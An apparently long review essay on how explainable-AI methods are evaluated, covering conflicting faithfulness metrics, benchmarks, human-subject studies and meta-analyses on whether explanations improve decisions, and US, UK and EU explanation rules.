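There are good reasons to doubt that success on artificial data carries over to real data. An artificial bird's wings can be removed to reveal a known background, but nobody can remove a cloudy patch from a chest X-ray and reveal the healthy lung that would have been there. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* placed simple shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer, and its models were about 99% accurate, so it was reasonable to assume that they relied on the shapes. The paper notes that many classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, often appear only with specific backgrounds, so the same assumption would fail there. The XAI-TRIS paper adds that its movable blocks stand out much more than most objects of interest in real pictures.

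The best of the nine methods also changed when the data changed from silhouettes to time series to a table. Neither XAI-TRIS nor the 2026 framework tested whether the methods that did well were also more useful on a real model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti present their benchmark as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

Failing a benchmark is somewhat more informative than passing it. If a method can't find a T-shaped block on a plain background, a hospital would need a good reason to trust it to find a tumour. But this holds only if the benchmark's definition of a right answer matches what the hospital wants to know. Clark, Wilming and Haufe concede that their benchmark could lead someone to reject a method that would have suited the real task.

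### What happens when twenty metrics vote

If no single metric is reliable, combining many might work better. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 17 explanation methods to photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, using nine datasets and several types of network. They scored the results with 20 metrics for faithfulness, stability and simplicity, which made 7,560 combinations. They turned the scores into rankings because the raw numbers have no common scale.

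The metrics often disagreed. On photographs, one method that uses a network's attention weights ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so a study that used only two or three metrics could have placed it first or as low as 17th, depending on which ones it chose. In a large majority of cases, the metrics agreed about three versions of SHAP significantly more than random rankings would, but for four other methods they did so in only about 27% of cases.

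Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, a method related to SHAP, as a first choice in many situations. They report that it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability, and that none of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had included it. Their results support the ranking for photographs and scans, but for three-dimensional shapes its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. It also came last of 17 methods for simplicity on photographs, although the researchers doubt the simplicity metrics. Those metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate one smooth highlighted region as more complex than a few scattered dots, and most people would probably disagree.

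The bigger limitation is that the study ranks the 17 methods against each other without testing whether any of them is faithful, so one would come first even if all were poor. An average rank also combines metrics that test different things, so it is hard to say what the top method is best at. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that rankings varied widely between datasets and types of network, whereas Klein and colleagues found them fairly stable within each kind of data. Klein and colleagues combined many results before ranking, which may have smoothed out some of the variation. A team with one model and one dataset won't have as many results to combine.

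### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin and colleagues (November 2026) argue that conflicts between metrics are largely to be expected, because the word "faithful" does not fully specify what to test. An explanation that lists "new device" could mean that the output depends on the new device, or that the new device is enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. In the fraud example, the first claim is false and the second is mostly true.

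They write a faithfulness metric in the general form

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

where *e* is the explanation. The formula contains three choices: which altered inputs ω to compare with the original (the distribution ν), what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (ℓ), and how to combine the results (𝒜). They show that eight existing metrics fit this form without any change to how those metrics rank explanations. Four of the eight illustrate the differences:

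| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts as favourable | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Listed features removed | The output falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | All other features removed | The output stays high | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Random changes of a stated kind | The scores predict the fall in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher total scores cause larger falls | Correlation |

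Shanklin and colleagues argue that each metric defines a different quantity, so researchers can't look for the most accurate one, and better measurement would not make them agree. The evaluator has to decide what the explanation claims and defend that decision. Shanklin and colleagues think three kinds of reasons can help: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it.

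Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the metrics share one concept of faithfulness, since all eight check a claim against the model's outputs. This conclusion follows partly from their general form, which admits only metrics that work this way. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the network's internal computation has a different concept, and would not be satisfied by any choice of altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of features, where it is convincing.

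### A bank's reasons for refusing credit

Their case study is a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons that US law requires lenders to give refused applicants. The company later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved one, using Shapley values to divide the difference in their predicted risk among the factors. The notice to the refused applicant lists the factors with the largest shares.

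Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to a faithfulness metric, though the bank's researchers did not present it as one. The metric involves replacing various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and recording how far the risk falls each time. The procedure selects the notice whose named factors best correlate with the large falls. Anyone who defends the procedure therefore has to defend the choices made in that metric, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them.

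The setting largely determines one of the choices, the reference. The notice explains why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, which suggests a comparison with someone who was approved. One example in the official guidance compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants who want to qualify next time also need to know where they fell short of the threshold, not how they differ from an ideal customer. These reasons favour a reference just above the threshold. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile on every feature.

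The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet if the credit-use figure was a reporting error, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

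The bank could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. This fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero, like the new device and new country in the fraud model. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement rule. They ask the bank to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what the applicant is told, and how this helps applicants find errors and improve.

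The method justified one choice, left another open, and did not address the remaining two, which are what counts as favourable and how to combine results. This is a modest result for an unusually well-documented setting, where official guidance already describes acceptable comparisons. A hospital that shows heatmaps to radiologists has less guidance to draw on. But the analysis did identify a specific way a notice can fail an applicant, which a high average score on several standard metrics could easily have hidden.

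### Whether the metrics are too unreliable to use

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover are much harsher, concluding from their decision trees that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", especially in medicine. They add that metrics give people more to take on trust. A doctor who cannot check the model has to trust the explanation method and the metric as well.

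Both sides are partly right because they are discussing different problems. When sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results for the fraud model, both metrics are working, and the conflict is useful. It shows that the new device is enough to raise the score but is not needed, so some other feature must be able to raise it too. An infidelity score that jumps from 6 to 86 million when the background changes is a different problem, because the metric is mainly measuring the model's confusion. Arguments about context cannot fix that, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that choosing the right thing to test does not ensure that the test works.

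*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sound as long as the team knows what each metric tests. Otherwise the team, like the practitioners with conflicting explanations, will have no good way to choose between conflicting numbers.

Measurement is easier when an explanation makes a definite claim. For a counterfactual, anyone can enter the changed values and see whether the decision changes. Stefanowski notes that there is no clear guidance on measuring counterfactuals beyond this check, because other aims, such as making the change small and keeping it realistic, can conflict. Attribution scores can also be tested. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of adjusting those features. The size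 of the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28), but their signs did not reliably predict the direction. The scores would therefore help a little in choosing which features to investigate, but not in deciding which way to adjust them.

### Evaluation cards

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (May 2026), Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard form for any paper that introduces a metric. They reviewed eleven surveys and found recurring problems: papers don't state which property a metric targets or where its results hold, seldom test how stable it is, rarely discuss conflicts with other metrics, and often provide no software.

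The card describes a metric in four parts. The first gives the metric's name, the property it targets and the level of evaluation, so that readers don't mistake a formula for a study of users. The second lists the models and data the metric suits and the assumptions behind it. The third covers software, evidence that the metric works, known failures and "gaming risk", which is how a method could score well without giving better explanations. The fourth covers conflicts with other metrics and which property should take priority in a given use.

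The gaming field is the card's most original. In the completed example for the deletion metric, the field includes a warning that a method could pick pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, which could make the model's confidence collapse even if those pixels mattered little to its prediction. A team that read this would know to repeat the test with a different way of filling in the removed pixels.

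The same example also wrongly describes a method that makes the model's confidence collapse as earning a "high" deletion score. A faster collapse leaves a smaller area under the curve, and a smaller area is better for deletion. The card has no field for the formula or for whether higher or lower scores are better, and adding both would take two lines. Cards would also cover only new metrics unless someone wrote them for the more than 400 in the VXAI catalogue. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that conferences add the card to their existing checklists, starting with small workshops. They have not yet tested whether people who use the cards choose better metrics.

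## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Only experiments with people can show whether a team's heatmaps help radiologists, even if the team has completed an evaluation card for every metric it uses. Few researchers run such experiments. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

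The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search did not include "user study", a very common name for such an experiment, and nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their conference papers, so the share is small by either count. Many of the 128 papers also had weak tests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Others just asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

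### Liking, trust, reliance and accuracy

Asking people whether an explanation is clear measures whether they like it. Guidelines often treat this as if it were the same as trusting the system, relying on it when it is right but not when it is wrong, or making better decisions. For example, the clinicians' ratings in CLIX-M measure opinions about explanations, not the accuracy of diagnoses.

A little arithmetic shows how these outcomes can come apart. Suppose an AI system is right in a share *p* of cases. People accept its answer in a share *a* of those cases. When the system is wrong, they reject its answer and find the right one in a share *r* of cases. Then

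$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

A hypothetical system is right about 80 of 100 scans. Without explanations, radiologists accept 85% of its correct answers and fix half of its mistakes, so they get 68 + 10 = 78 scans right. With persuasive explanations, they accept 95% of the correct answers but fix only 10% of the mistakes, so they get 76 + 2 = 78 right. The radiologists trust the system more, follow it more often, and would probably praise the explanations in a survey, but they make 22 errors in both cases.

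Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, similarly found that explanations made people more confident in their answers without making them right more often. They asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by working out which panel was missing from a pattern. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

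The researchers then gave similar puzzles to 100 people in five groups, choosing puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People who read explanations written by a language model accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes. People who instead saw the AI's estimated probability for each option accepted 75.8% of its correct answers and corrected 37.5% of its mistakes. With only 20 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant, though one came close. The groups with AI support also did not differ significantly in accuracy.

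Explanations worked much better for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, while people who also read the language model's explanation got 72.5% right, more than the AI alone. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and fixed more of its mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%). One plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. The groups were small here too, and even the best one left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

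Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for such measurements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which people's stated reliance on the AI correlated at only 0.26 with how often they used its explanations, accounting for about 7% of the variation. People who consulted the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust score can therefore accompany careful checking, and a company that tried to raise the score might discourage the checking that catches errors.

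### AI with explanations against AI without

An experiment that compares explained AI with no AI at all can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the participants also receive the AI's predictions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Accuracy was six percentage points higher with explained AI than with no AI, but the heatmap accounts for at most 0.8 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, some of that 0.8 may have come from looking at the scans again.

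The better comparison gives both groups the same predictions and only one group the explanations. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends adding a third group that also receives information about uncertainty, and recording when doctors override the AI. The LSAT and puzzle experiments suggest that the third group is worthwhile, because probabilities might help people in some tasks where explanations do not.

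The effect of an explanation is harder to isolate with language models, because asking a model to explain its reasoning can change its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who received a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4, now an old model, were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received a plain answer. But the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. On the cases where the model was either right in every group or wrong in every group, the gap shrank to 4.4 points (94.0% against 89.6%) and was not statistically significant.

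Dropping the other cases also made a real benefit harder to detect. A statistical model that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI was right still showed an advantage for the step-by-step explanations, so they may well have helped. The format given to a third group probably did some harm. It was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, which resembles the way doctors normally reason. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a wrong answer on its own.

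### The average effect of adding explanations

The most direct summary of the evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which statistically combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study measured how often people chose the right answer in classification tasks. The comparison of explained AI with no support included 4,589 participants, and the comparison with AI alone included 7,706.

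Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
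| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means a randomly chosen person with AI and explanations would beat one with neither about 64% of the time. A difference of 0.09 means someone with explanations would beat someone with the same AI but no explanations about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's predictions.

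A small effect could still be worth having. If radiologists' scores typically varied by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be 0.9 of a point, or 900 fewer errors in a hospital network that reads 100,000 scans a year. But the effect may not be real. Haag rated each study with a standard tool for finding weaknesses in randomised trials, such as poor random assignment or selective reporting. In the comparison with AI alone, the benefit was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but the interval includes zero without them. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies showed the larger benefit.

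Results varied moderately between studies. Removing five unusual results out of 68 eliminated most of the variation and left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. The results also fit a simpler interpretation, in which explanations make little difference in most classification experiments and a large difference, for better or worse, in a few. New studies need to confirm this interpretation, because removing the most extreme results always reduces variation.

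The benefit did not differ significantly between types of explanation, which is a reason for guidelines not to rank them. Feature attributions had an average benefit of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and only the figure for feature attributions differed significantly from zero. These results are far from proving that the types are equally useful. The interval for counterfactuals, from −0.26 to 0.21, is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a noticeable harm.

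Most of the articles did not report whether their explanations were accurate, so Haag could not test whether faithful explanations helped more than unfaithful ones. Bad explanations may have lowered the average, but a hospital would need a way to identify the good ones, and the metrics available for that often conflict.

### Whether people need feedback

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It used 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23).

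Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

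Explanations made no detectable difference to this combined performance. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. The researchers suggested that others give the subject less attention. This evidence is less direct than Haag's meta-analysis because it mostly compares separate experiments, which also had different tasks and participants.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this conclusion was premature. They went back to the same 74 papers and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of them. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way to find out when the AI had been wrong.

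Explanations could be much less useful without feedback on whether the AI was right. Someone who sees a heatmap highlight a branch and later learns that the AI misidentified the bird may start to distrust its answer whenever the heatmap misses the bird. Without feedback, they have no evidence about which heatmaps accompany mistakes. The results fit this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

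This is a correlation across experiments. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, recruit more motivated people or use different AI systems, and any of these could produce the same pattern. For example, combined performance was 0.46 where people alone beat the AI and −0.54 where the AI alone beat people. If experiments with feedback more often used tasks that people do better than the AI, feedback would appear to help even if it had no effect.

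Berger and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for each factor in the original analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. This does not rule out combinations of factors or differences that nobody recorded. Only 24 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for them includes zero. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and give everyone the same predictions.

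Even if feedback works, some organisations cannot provide it. A radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result or never hear it, and a bank cannot find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Such organisations could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, although nobody knows how long the learning would last.

There is more evidence on newer AI, but it is no more direct. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

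The gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation. Like the neurosurgeons' six-point gain, this is weak evidence for explanations because the comparison is with people who had no AI. Systems that explain themselves may also give better answers. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested, so the result is more a reason to run experiments on explanations from generative AI than to recommend them.

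### What clinical reviews count

Reviewers of clinical studies usually count how many reported a benefit instead of calculating an average. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only experiments with at least 30 health professionals who had relevant knowledge. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images and set no minimum size. The median study had ten clinicians.

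| Outcome | Jackson and colleagues | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find the explanations useful | Not counted for explanations | 20 of 22 positive, 2 mixed |
| Trust | 4 of 10 higher, 3 lower, 3 unchanged | 24 of 33 positive, 7 mixed, 1 unchanged, 1 negative |
| Quality of decisions | 5 of 13 better, 6 unchanged, 2 worse | 23 of 34 positive, 6 mixed, 4 unchanged, 1 negative |
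| Resisting wrong advice | 3 studies found explanations made it harder | 2 of 6 positive, 1 mixed, 1 unchanged, 2 negative |

In the imaging review, the results were less favourable for outcomes closer to patient safety. Clinicians nearly always found explanations useful, but only two of the six studies that measured safety found an improvement. Both tested designs meant to stop doctors from accepting the AI's advice too readily. In one of the other studies, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

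Higher trust isn't always an improvement either. Jackson and colleagues point out that in some studies explanations lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong, as good explanations should. They recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when they should. A review that counts every rise in trust as positive will count some dangerous explanations as successes.

Both reviews include few tests in real clinical work. The imaging review describes one in an emergency department, where 45 doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. This is only one hospital tool, but it shows how a system that performs well in an experiment could have no effect in practice.

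### Why counts and averages disagree

The imaging review reports that explanations improved decisions in about two-thirds of studies, whereas the average effect in Haag is close to zero. Part of this gap comes from the comparison groups. The imaging review accepted studies that compared explained AI with no AI, and it lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results. Haag separated the two comparisons and found an effect nearly six times as large when explained AI was compared with no support.

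A count also doesn't reflect the size or reliability of each result. A gain of two points among ten clinicians counts as much as a gain of ten points among a hundred. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of their studies as at high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to every study with fewer than ten clinicians. If weak studies exaggerate benefits here as they did in the meta-analysis, many of the positive results would shrink or disappear in better experiments.

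Counts can also make a treatment look worse than it is. Suppose the true effect of explanations were 0.09. An experiment with 43 people in each of two groups, which matches the median study size in the review by Jackson and colleagues, would detect a significant benefit only about 6% of the time. It would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one. The six studies that found no effect are therefore weak evidence that explanations do nothing.

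By the same calculation, 13 experiments of that size should produce about one significant benefit, but the review found five. Either some explanations help clinicians much more than the overall average suggests, or the published results are too favourable. The calculation is rough, because experiments in which each clinician works both with and without explanations can detect smaller effects. Still, it suggests that the five positive studies are worth repeating with more people.

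Averages can hide opposite effects. Some of the mixed results in the imaging review came from explanations that improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, explanations added 24 points on the LSAT questions and nothing on the puzzles, so an average of 12 would not be accurate for either task. A hospital deciding whether to show heatmaps would learn more from a trial of its own tool than from a summary of other studies. A guideline that told hospitals to add explanations to existing AI tools because explanations generally reduce errors would go beyond the evidence.

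### Debugging, auditing and contesting decisions

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people gave the right answer to individual cases with an AI's help. We can learn little from a small effect on accuracy about how well explanations serve other purposes. Haag left out explanations that developers use to diagnose models, as well as 15 articles in which participants predicted what a model would do. The analysis also did not cover speed, mental effort or long-term learning. These exclusions made the studies easier to compare, but removed some of the uses for which explanations look most promising.

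When a developer uses LIME to discover that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting", the benefit comes from repairing the model. An experiment with the unrepaired model would miss that benefit. A better test would give developers several models, some with planted flaws, and show explanations to only half of the developers. The researchers could then count how many flaws each group found and how many sound models each group wrongly rejected. The second count matters because an explanation that makes every model look suspicious would also help people find all the flaws.

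Auditors need a similar test with a different task, such as finding out whether a hiring model treats men and women differently. In their healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found hardly any studies of model improvement or auditing. Evidence on these uses is therefore missing mostly because few experiments have been done, and guideline writers should not take its absence as evidence that explanations fail.

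A refused loan applicant, by contrast, needs to find any mistake in their file and get the decision changed. Researchers could give volunteers realistic refusal letters based on files with known errors, vary the explanation in the letter, and count how many people find the error and ask for the right correction. They should also include some correct refusals, to see whether the explanation leads people to file appeals they cannot win.

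## What laws and standards require before the evidence is in

American lenders must give refused applicants their reasons, whether or not anyone has tested which reasons help people find mistakes. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies elsewhere have also written rules and advice about explaining AI decisions without waiting for experiments. This can be reasonable, since a law that only requires banks to give their true reasons needs very little evidence, but it leaves the banks to work out how to comply.

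### The American duty to give reasons

A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, both the wording of the regulations and the purposes of the laws behind them require these reasons to reflect what the model actually based its decision on. The law therefore requires faithfulness, but it does so in ordinary language that doesn't settle which of the conflicting metrics to use.

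A lender can also choose among several true explanations. The applicant with 13 points fell short mainly on savings compared with the average applicant, but mainly on years in the job compared with the average approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier warnings that this ambiguity lets companies pick explanations that are hard to contest. A lender that wanted fewer disputes could use whichever comparison gives the reason applicants find hardest to check, and its notices would still be accurate.

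### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed principles for every kind of AI system that is meant to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list them as follows:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
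- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple, for instance, could answer that it found no bird.

The principle of explanation sets no standard of quality, so a wrong or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The requirements that explanations be meaningful and accurate do set one, but they can conflict. A full account of a model may be too long for most people to follow, and a short one leaves things out. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues cite, people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of how it worked, perhaps because the full version gave them too much information. NIST therefore allows flexibility in how accuracy is measured,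 but gives no rule for how much detail a team may leave out.

NIST developed the principles through a public workshop and a round of comments, so they rest more on consultation than on a systematic review. In the report, Phillips and colleagues describe LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and other methods but don't recommend any. They write that work on measuring meaningfulness is ongoing and that researchers are still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. They left knowledge limits out of their chapter on evaluation because they knew of so little work on the subject.

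NIST published at least one principle before anyone had an established way to test for it. It acknowledged this and presented the principles as a roadmap for future measurement. They work well for that purpose, but they would be a poor basis for certifying products, because two inspectors could apply them to the same product and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### British guidance and its status

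British guidance comes much closer to naming tools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, after a government request in 2018. *Part 2*, the volume for technical teams, states that it sets out good practice and is not a statutory code.

One chapter, *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, includes a checklist that a team with a black-box model is supposed to use to confirm that it has included a visualisation of how the model works, an account of which variables matter and how they interact, and counterfactual tools for individual cases. A lender that followed the list would have some form of feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. FUTURE-AI's panel, by contrast, mentioned specific methods only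 as examples.

The ICO also tells organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes when the data describe people's behaviour or social characteristics. It says financial-sector standards largely require transparent systems for loan decisions, so its advice to banks is roughly the same as Rudin's. For biological and physical data, such as a hospital's scans, it accepts more complex models and would give a lot of weight to accuracy and safety where the stakes are high, which is closer to London's advice.

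The ICO's *Annexe 3* warns that there is no agreed size for the neighbourhood LIME uses around a case, and that small changes in this setting can produce very different explanations. It adds that SHAP's sampling assumes independent features, and that the choice of counterfactuals can seem arbitrary. Yet the checklist asks teams to confirm that all their tools convey the model's results "reliably and clearly" without setting a minimum standard for reliability.

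The annexe does recommend one number, R², as a good measure of how closely a simpler model approximates the black box it imitates. R² is the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the copy reproduces. But a copy can match a model's outputs fairly well and still give the wrong reasons for them, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, though it was still online in July 2026. In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions under the new Act. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), the draft would require organisations to tell people which "specific aspects of their case" influenced the decision, and repeating the privacy notice would not be enough. This wording rules out giving only a general description of the model, but doesn't specify how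 to identify the aspects that mattered.

Regulations in force since May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The law firm expects the code to take effect in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

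### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides the Act's explanation duties into three layers. Under Article 11, the company that provides the system must write technical documentation covering its design, logic and performance. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company must supply instructions to organisations that use the system, covering its purpose, its limits, how to interpret its outputs and how people should oversee it. Under Article 86, an organisation that uses the system to support a decision about someone must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

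Articles 13 and 86 cover explanations for different readers. A software company would have to tell a bank how to interpret a risk score, and the bank would have to tell a refused applicant what part the score played in the decision. The applicant might want a counterfactual, while the bank's staff might need to know when the score is unreliable.

The EU has postponed many of these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act were due to start. For stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Chapter III includes Article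 13 but not Article 86, so the delay does not by itself settle when the right to an explanation begins, and a bank should check that date separately.

| Text | Legal force | Explanation method | Test of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Law | Open | Reasons must be accurate, with no set measure |
| NIST's principles | Proposal | Describes several, recommends none | Understandable and accurate, with no set measure |
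| ICO and Turing guidance | Good practice, under review | Names kinds of tool and often prefers interpretable models | Reliable and accurate, with no pass mark |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, from December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Open | Instructions must cover how to interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law | Open | "Clear and meaningful" |

These texts describe an intended result and leave most or all of the choice of method to others, so none of them would be proved wrong if SHAP turned out to be a poor method.

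### Ten methods scored against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to make that choice for the AI Act. They started from 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation methods and concentrated on methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. They gave ten methods marks from 1 (property absent) to 5 (fully present) on seven properties. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. The compliance score of method *a* for article *r* is

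$$S(a,r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}_r|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{R}_r} \frac{\sum_{s \in p} \lambda_s \cdot \text{mark}(a,s)}{\sum_{s \in p} \lambda_s}$$

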